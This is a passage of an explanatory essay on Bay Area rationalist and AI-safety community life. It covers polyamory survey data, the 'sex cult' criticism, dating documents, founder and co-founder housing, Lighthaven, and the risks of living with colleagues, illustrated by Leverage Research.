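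Other critics think that polyamory makes people unhappy in general. One man told Alexander that competition for women had made friendships in his polyamorous circle false and shallow, and suggested that attractive men gain at the expense of others. Alexander tested part of this by checking whether romantic satisfaction was more closely correlated with social status for polyamorous men than for monogamous men. The correlations were nearly the same, at 0.31 and 0.32. In his 2017 survey, polyamorous readers rated their romantic satisfaction slightly higher than monogamous readers did (6.6 against 6.0) and their lives overall about the same. Fifteen percent of polyamorous readers had children, compared with 27% of monogamous readers, who were about two years older on average.

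These figures are evidence against the idea that polyamory usually makes people miserable. They are much less useful for judging the risk to newcomers, because people who tried polyamory, hated it and went back to monogamy count as monogamous in such a survey.

### The "sex cult" charge

Outsiders have long called the rationalists a sex cult, and some members have done so as a joke. Falkovich opened his 2019 post with a quip from a book about the community, which said that it "isn't just a sex cult" and also does other great things. By 2026 critics were using the phrase to argue about who should influence AI policy. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, describes the centre of the field as "a sex cult started by a fan fiction author", meaning Yudkowsky, and everyone else in the field as a smokescreen.

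Much of the essay concerns Yudkowsky's influence, which is real. He introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, and Sam Altman has said he was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This influence is not evidence about how people in AI safety live, and neither is Gyges's quote from an OpenAI employee who uses the phrase "sex cult" but still takes Yudkowsky's opinions about AI seriously.

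The survey results don't fit the charge well. Most LessWrong users don't prefer polyamory, and 84% of those who answered in 2023 had never had a romantic relationship with anyone they met through the community. Yudkowsky is open about being polyamorous, but Falkovich found that the word never appears in the Sequences, the long series of essays that founded the movement.

These figures alone can't refute the "sex cult" charge, because they describe an international readership and the charge is about Berkeley. If the 60% estimate is right, most effective altruists in the Bay Area are polyamorous. But a cult requires control over its members, and a high rate of polyamory is not evidence of control. A few small groups on the edge of the community did become high-demand groups, but what happened in them is weak evidence about the many people who work on AI safety. The complaints about pressure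 and power have much better support, and the "sex cult" label makes them easier to dismiss.

### Oakland's law

Polyamorous people also face prejudice from outside. One Oakland tenant told KQED (2024) that his relationships had caused trouble with a landlord or main tenant in each of his last four homes. He said one prospective landlord had insulted him and given him no application form.

In April 2024 Oakland's city council banned discrimination based on "diverse family structures" in housing and at businesses, with a financial penalty if city services violate the ban. The law was the first of its kind on the West Coast, after similar ones in Somerville and Cambridge, Massachusetts. It protects families with several partners, as well as single parents, step-families, multigenerational households and people in asexual relationships. KQED's list of protected groups doesn't include friends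 who share a house, so the law may do little for group houses unless some of the residents are also partners or family.

The California Family Council, a Christian group, called the plans in Oakland and Berkeley "cultural suicide" and argued that children do best with a married mother and father. Berkeley's council scheduled a vote on the same legislation for 7 May 2024.

### Dating documents

A dating document, or "date-me doc", is a long public profile in which a person describes themselves and the partner they seek. The format varies, but most contain photographs, basic facts, some personal reflections and a list of preferences, which may cover whether the person wants children and whether they want or refuse a polyamorous partner. Stating such preferences before a first date can save time, and supporters hope to avoid dating someone for years before discovering a disagreement that the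 document could have revealed.

The documents, which Alexander calls a local phenomenon, soon reached a wider audience. According to Giddy's *'Date Me Docs' Are Personal Ads for the Modern Era*, an AI researcher in San Francisco who had seen others try them posted his own on Twitter in August 2022, and the tweet received about 500,000 views. He later found a partner, although it isn't clear that the document helped. Volunteers then began collecting links in public directories, where readers could browse the documents and write to the people behind them.

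Maia Adar used one of these directories to contact about 150 people who had written dating documents, and 51 of them replied. Of those 51, 67% were men, about the same share as among all writers of such documents, and the average age was 32. Half said they had written one because they "might as well", while 39% believed it had great potential to help them find a partner. That 39% spent an average of 6.4 hours writing, about twice as long as the others.

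At least 74% of the respondents eventually heard from somebody because of their document. Dates were less common, and Adar roughly estimated that 20% ended up in a relationship, similar to the success rate of dating apps. People who had spent longer on the document got far more messages, as did women, younger people, polyamorous people and those who wanted children.

The 20% success rate represents only about ten of the 51 respondents. More than half had published their documents less than six months earlier, so some may have found a partner later. The survey may understate how well the documents work if people who had already found a partner left the directory, or overstate it if those people were keener to reply. It also does not show that spending more hours on writing brings more messages, since people who write at length may be more serious about dating.

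### Can a document predict attraction?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known in the community, thinks public dating documents can't do what their writers want. Research suggests that lists of traits and preferences don't predict which two people will suit each other. If so, a long list mainly drives away people who might have been a good match. Gwern thinks meeting more people matters most in dating.

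Some of the best evidence for this comes from speed dating. In a 2017 experiment by the psychologist Samantha Joel and colleagues, students answered questions about their personalities, values and ideal partners, then went on four-minute dates with twelve people. The answers explained 10 to 20% of the differences in how desirable people were overall, but almost nothing about why one particular person liked another.

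Alexander replied that this did not prove much. The students attended the same university, so they were already similar in age and education, and four minutes is hardly enough time to discuss children or politics. Outside the laboratory, people strongly tend to pair with others like themselves, and only about 4% of American marriages are between a Democrat and a Republican.

He also estimated the share of women who met each of his own seven requirements. He guessed that a third were the right age, half wanted marriage and children, and 10% were polyamorous. His estimates for the other four were 20%, 60%, 60% and 25%. Multiplied together, these leave about one woman in 3,300. He settled on one in 500 because the requirements overlap. Polyamorous people are less likely to be religious, for example. In a large city, one in 500 is still thousands of people. He dated several of them and married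 one, which would have taken much longer if he had met people at random.

Another objection is that attraction can't be put into words. Some of Alexander's readers found the documents cold and would rather talk to people, and one thought chance meetings are part of the romance. A study of twins gives them some support. Husbands were only slightly more attracted to their wife's identical twin than chance would predict, although written descriptions of the two sisters would have been much the same.

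Alexander responded by inventing five short profiles, including a Taylor Swift fan who loves nightclubs and an economics student who names the rooms of her house after poor countries. He predicted that most readers would strongly prefer one to the others, and thought they would be right to. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Dating Preferences* had failed completely on Tinder, where people choose mainly by photograph, but had met his wife on OkCupid when it still relied on long profiles. This reader suspected that a sizeable minority of people need text to become interested in anyone, and that the majority can't imagine this.

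Alexander has the better argument about requirements, and Gwern about chemistry. A reader can learn from a document that the writer is polyamorous or wants three children, and chemistry won't resolve a disagreement about either, but the reader can't learn whether the two of them will enjoy each other's company. The documents therefore make the most sense for people who want something unusual, as many in Berkeley do. Someone with ordinary requirements loses more by publishing a long list, because most of the people it puts off would have been worth meeting.

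## Living with colleagues: founder houses and AI safety workers, 2021 to 2026

Some shared houses in the Bay Area exist to bring colleagues together. In a founder house, the organisers choose residents based on the companies or research projects the residents are starting, and many residents work at home. Most founder houses belong to San Francisco's general technology scene rather than to the rationalist community, but they are a useful comparison because people who work on AI safety in Berkeley often live with others in their field.

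### How founder houses work

The organisers of a founder house choose people by project and expect them to leave, while the residents of an ordinary group house want someone pleasant and reasonably tidy who will stay. According to Asterisk, HF0, an accelerator (a programme that helps new companies through their first months), gives founders three-month residencies in the Archbishop's Mansion, a San Francisco house from 1904. One of HF0's own founders calls it a "monastery of code".

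Founder houses may also provide meals, cleaning, office and lab space, and computing power for training language models, so that residents have little to think about except work. HF0 pays for female founders to freeze their eggs. One of the Asterisk article's two writers had attended the HF0 programme, so the other reported the part about HF0.

Earlier houses were much less comfortable. In 2016 a house called Mission Control charged $950 to $1,450 a month, and its residents, aged 18 to 23, slept on mattresses on the floor. By the start of 2023, Hayes Valley had so many "hacker houses" that people nicknamed it Cerebral Valley. According to Fortune (2023), the biggest was Genesis House, which had 21 bedrooms and opened in March 2021. Some organisers have since tired of living this way. The founder of Solaris, a group of seven neighbouring flats for founders, told Asterisk at 27 that he no longer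 enjoyed living with 30 people and had moved in with a few roommates.

### The Archive

The Archive, near Dolores Park in San Francisco, falls somewhere between the two types. Its website calls it a "long-term coliving house" and lists an oceanographer and a chemical biologist among the residents, as well as company founders. It began with ten friends and grew from 10 to 20 bedrooms over five years, with about 50 residents and subletters in all. These figures come from The Neighborhood, a nonprofit that Archive resident Jason Benn later founded to start similar houses.

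Benn credits the house with the founding teams of 14 companies and about a dozen researchers. Together, he says, these teams raised $859 million and co-authored GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A third of the founding teams told him the house had been pivotal. Benn is confident that without The Archive he would still be an ordinary software engineer at a random start-up.

The house's residents might have succeeded without it. Of the 19 residents on the website's undated list, four had worked at OpenAI, a fifth had built a catering company with more than 150 staff, and a sixth had been chief of staff at Dropbox. People with careers like these have a good chance of raising money wherever they live, and OpenAI's researchers could have worked on GPT-3 while living elsewhere.

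As a house becomes known for successful people, more successful people apply, and most of the 50 arrived after the first ten residents. Benn would probably object that those ten were ambitious but, in his words, "not obviously outlier", and that may be true of them.

The total is also hard to interpret. It averages about $61 million per team, but start-up funding is very uneven, so one or two companies could have raised most of it. If a third of the 14 teams called the house pivotal, about nine did not. A better test would compare people who got a room with similar people who narrowly missed one, but nobody seems to have tried this.

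Some residents of the Archive also worked together. For example, three of the listed residents worked at the same recruiting start-up. But two of those three had already founded another company together, so the house may have had little to do with their partnership.

Benn's nonprofit wants to open 10 to 20 such houses within one walkable square mile of San Francisco. For each house, it invites 75 to 125 people to a themed conference, picks two or three leaders from the volunteers, and lets them recruit the other residents. Everyone who moves in has passed two "vibe checks", one to be invited and one to be recruited. This may well produce pleasant houses full of successful people, but the stricter selection would make it even harder to tell how much the houses contributed to their residents' success.

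One planned house had 18 bedrooms and the working title "Aligned AGI House", after the goal of building AI that matches human abilities and reliably does what people want. But Benn told Asterisk in 2024 that the project was "not about building AI hacker houses". By then he was more interested in cohousing, because he thinks shared houses suit people who want to meet dozens or hundreds of new people a year, and few parents of small children want that. Alicorn wanted a baugruppe for much the same reason.

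### Co-founder rooms and company flats

In 2026 San Francisco landlords were advertising a simpler option, the "co-founder room". Hoodline's *Inside S.F.'s Scrappy Co-Founder Crash Pads Fueling the AI Gold Rush* (2026), an AI-assisted rewrite of a New York Post report, describes one in the Marina District for about $3,455 a month, including furniture, cleaning and utilities. For another $300 the host would split the bed into two singles. The base rent was about 15% less than that of the median one-bedroom flat in the city that June, and two and a half times the price of a room in Berkeley. Two founders sharing the room at that rent would pay about $1,730 each.

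Many of these rooms have a minimum stay of 30 days because San Francisco tightly regulates shorter stays. Some operators add demo nights and introductions to investors. A host quoted in Briefly's *Inside San Francisco's 'co-founder rooms'*, which reproduces parts of a California Post story, said demand had grown over the last couple of years with remote work and AI projects. Hosts have a reason to say so, but rising San Francisco rents make it believable. People with less money can rent a bunk for $700 a month in a room with 30 other adults, according to KQED's *For $700 a Month, Sleeping Pods Make SF More Affordable*.

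Companies have also started to house their staff. Fortune's *AI startups are leasing luxury apartments in San Francisco* (2025) covered firms that rent flats for employees. *There is no ceiling* (Neely, 2026) described a recent Stanford graduate who wanted to buy a house near OpenAI's headquarters for his small AI team. He offered 30% over the asking price in cash but did not get the house.

Some AI founders worth billions still share homes, according to NDTV, which blames the city's housing crisis. These founders can afford to live alone, so they presumably also like the company or the short walk to work.

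AGI House, in the suburb of Hillsborough, drew well-known guests to its weekly hackathons. Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes complaints about the house, including one from a woman who reportedly climbed a gate to escape a resident's repeated pressure for sex. AGI House is a general tech house, so the complaints are not evidence about rationalist houses in Berkeley.

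### How AI safety workers find a room in Berkeley

Newcomers to Berkeley's AI safety scene can look for a room through the community before trying the open market. A Facebook group for effective altruists and rationalists in the East Bay lists vacant rooms and spare couches. Since 2025, newcomers have also been able to submit a form with their dates. A volunteer forwards the form to the managers of Berkeley group houses, and a manager with a free room contacts the applicant. For short visits, they can also use EA Houses, a directory that works like couchsurfing.

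The form is useful for an intern who needs a room for one summer, since a manager can match those dates with a resident's absence. Newcomers can also use it without knowing which houses exist. But the manager still decides whom to answer, and the market depends so much on personal contacts that a person with friends in the house has an advantage. The volunteer who runs the form encourages people to ask for help even when they feel awkward about it.

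Other group houses have a more formal system. According to Asterisk, Haight St. Commons links over two dozen shared households on both sides of the bay, and people can apply to any of them with a single form. Some people skip the networks, including one member of the Berkeley scene who found an eight-bedroom house on Craigslist.

Finding a room through the community is quick, and it reassures people who are moving a long way for a short contract. The people who help them find a room may later be their colleagues or review their grant applications.

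### From living rooms to Lighthaven

Group houses used to double as meeting places. Event Horizon, for example, hosted the weekly EA meetup. Some events, including Secular Solstice, a yearly winter gathering, had grown too large for any house before the pandemic. Part of this social life has since moved to Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference centre run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also hosts LessWrong.

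In *Public hands*, the artist and writer Thornton (2026) describes an evening there for people afraid that AI will kill them. Guests sat on folding chairs under tents with gas heaters, and there were outdoor couches, artificial grass, gluten-free pizza and an expensive espresso machine. The moderator said 500 people were present, but Thornton put the audience at about 70, falling to about 30 by the end. Posters in the buildings advertised a march from OpenAI's offices to Anthropic's and on to City Hall to ask for a pause in AI development.

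At one point the moderator asked sceptics to raise their hands, then sent them to another room with one of the panellists. Thornton thought this was meant to remove awkward people from the audience, but it could equally have been an attempt to give them a proper discussion.

*Public hands* is hostile satire, so its physical details are more useful than its judgements. Thornton jokes that people at Lighthaven are "maybe having orgies", but supports this only with a link to Gyges's essay, and nothing in the description of the evening suggests it.

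The visit does show one advantage of a dedicated venue. Thornton came with a friend at short notice, ate the pizza, disagreed with nearly everything and went home. That would be awkward in somebody's living room, and much more awkward for someone who lived there. People who can meet colleagues at a venue also have less need to live with them. San Francisco's tech scene has moved in the same direction with The Commons, a 4,200-square-foot library and coffee shop that Benn helped to start in 2022.

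Lighthaven, however, replaces only part of what a group house offers. It can host large events, but it doesn't give people housemates to eat breakfast with or lower their rent.

### The case for and against living with colleagues

The simplest reason to live with colleagues is that a room in a shared Berkeley home costs about $900 a month less than a new one-bedroom flat. Sharing also provides company. One organiser told Asterisk that people in the San Francisco houses had often been lonely before they arrived and would have found it very hard to make friends. Housemates in the same field can explain an unfamiliar paper over dinner or mention a job before anyone advertises it.

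According to the Asterisk article, the people who run San Francisco's houses also believe that meeting the wrong person does little harm, while meeting the right one can be worth almost anything. This makes much more sense at a party, where a guest can walk away from a bore, than in a house where the wrong person is a manager who lives across the hall.

Suppose a researcher shares a house with her manager and two members of their team. If the manager fires her, the two of them will still live together, and the other housemates may feel they have to take sides. Moving to her own apartment would cost an extra $900 a month just as her salary stops. Knowing this, she may keep quiet about problems at work that she would otherwise raise.

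The manager also has a conflict of interest. If the researcher loses her job and moves out, her housemates must fill her room or cover her share of the rent. A manager who pays part of that rent benefits from keeping her employed, even when her work is poor. The same problem arises when someone reviews a housemate's grant application. Even if the reviewer judges it honestly, other applicants cannot know that.

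Most of these difficulties depend on how much power one housemate has over another. Two programmers at different organisations may gossip too much about work, but neither can fire the other. Someone whose employer also provides their room can lose the job and the room at the same time. A founder house has some of this risk, but at HF0 everybody knows the arrangement will end after three months.

An interviewee in Brennan's August 2025 article on dysfunctional rationalist groups had seen some people have very good experiences in organisations where others had very bad ones. She thought one major difference was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. In her view, nothing can replace a good "BATNA", a negotiation theory term for what a person can fall back on if no agreement is reached. For somebody in a shared house, that might mean savings and a friend outside the group with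 a spare couch.

### Leverage Research

Brennan's main example of work and home life merging is Leverage Research, whose live-in headquarters hosted the first international EA summit. Its researchers lived together because it seemed a reasonable way to save money, and they mostly made friends and dated within the group. Leverage provided meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after them during mental health crises. Many ended up getting almost everything from Leverage, their outside friendships faded, and some felt helpless when they left.

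Leverage also ran psychological experiments on its own researchers. Its "Connection Theory" was meant to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and researchers drew charts of one another's mental processes in sessions that could last hours. In an exercise called belief reporting, they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them, take the result seriously and end the relationship.

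Researchers at Leverage later came to think that mental processes could pass between people through subtle facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Many then began to believe in the occult more literally. Eventually, even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. Leverage finally broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

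Shared housing made these problems harder to escape, but Brennan doesn't present it as the main cause. Most interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves did the damage and that isolation made it worse. Two management habits also contributed. Leverage disliked firing people, so it moved researchers between teams even when they were being harmed or were harming others. Its teams also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't tell that something was wrong elsewhere.

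Some teams stayed fairly normal to the end. A team that developed a cryptocurrency, for example, worked better than those that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another. The Center for Applied Rationality also studied how people think, but it tested most new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

### How far Brennan's advice can be trusted

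Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have several groups of friends (ideally including some who aren't rationalists), and to be careful about joining a high-demand group if they have nowhere else to go. One interviewee judged whether a project had become a cult by whether its members regularly left both the house and the office. Brennan recommends that people worried about a friend stay in touch without attacking the group, since criticism tends to push members into defending it.

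The evidence behind this advice is thin. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups including Leverage, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, and the Zizians, a small group with links to six violent deaths. Brennan also spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Those ties probably made people more candid, but the sample depended on whom Brennan knew. Brennan could not interview any former Zizians, because there are none, and admits that the account of the group's inner life is speculative.

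The bigger problem is that Brennan started mainly from groups that had gone wrong, so the interviews can't show how often living with colleagues ends badly. Nobody has a reason to write an article about a house where AI safety researchers get on well. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Ian Duncan (2026) takes a harsher view in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, arguing that the community's history of "abusive experiments" matters now that its former members are asking the public to trust them on AI. Neither compares rationalists with similar groups of young people.

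Benton House is another reason to doubt the advice about housing. It also combined a home with a shared mission, yet it turned out reasonably well, so living with colleagues can't be what separates good groups from bad ones.

The advice is still sensible as a precaution, because people rarely know in advance which kind of group they are joining. Therapy is the easiest part to separate, since a therapist outside the group costs about the same as one inside it, and it is a warning sign if the group objects. An AI safety researcher can separate work from housing by living with rationalists from other organisations. This saves as much rent as living with teammates, and the researcher still has a home if the job ends.
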